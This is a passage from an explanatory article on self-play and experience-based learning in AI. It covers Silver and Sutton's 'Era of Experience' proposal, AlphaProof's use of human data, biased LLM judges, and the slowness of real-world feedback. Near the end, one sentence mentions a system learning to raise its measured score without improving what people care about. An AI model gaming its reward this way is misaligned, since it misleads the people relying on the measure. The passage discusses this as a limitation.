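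All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and it is unknown whether the results would hold for much larger ones. Running self-play before ordinary training may be a more practical use. A model trained this way needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters. By the end, the two models' errors were much closer together, and the comparison does not count the self-play itself.

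### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton make the general case for moving beyond human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that useful human text is running out and that a system can't discover what people don't know by imitating them. They propose that future systems learn mainly from long periods of interaction with the world. These systems would be rewarded for measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, and user feedback would adjust which results count. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

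The argument is strongest where a verifier exists, and Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an example. But AlphaProof trained on human proofs throughout and took most of its problems from people, so such a system may still use a lot of human data. Its success is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing that data.

Many valuable tasks also lack a reliable measure of success. According to the survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues, most research on self-play for language models concerns tasks with verifiable answers. They also tested nine models as judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Without written criteria, the judges preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Explicit criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, but someone has to write them. Even when success can be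 measured, a system may learn to improve the measurement without improving what people care about.

Real-world experience is also slow to collect. AlphaGo Zero could finish a game in about a minute, whereas a medical treatment may take years to show its effects. A simulator would be faster, but people would have to build it from what they already know or train it on real-world data.
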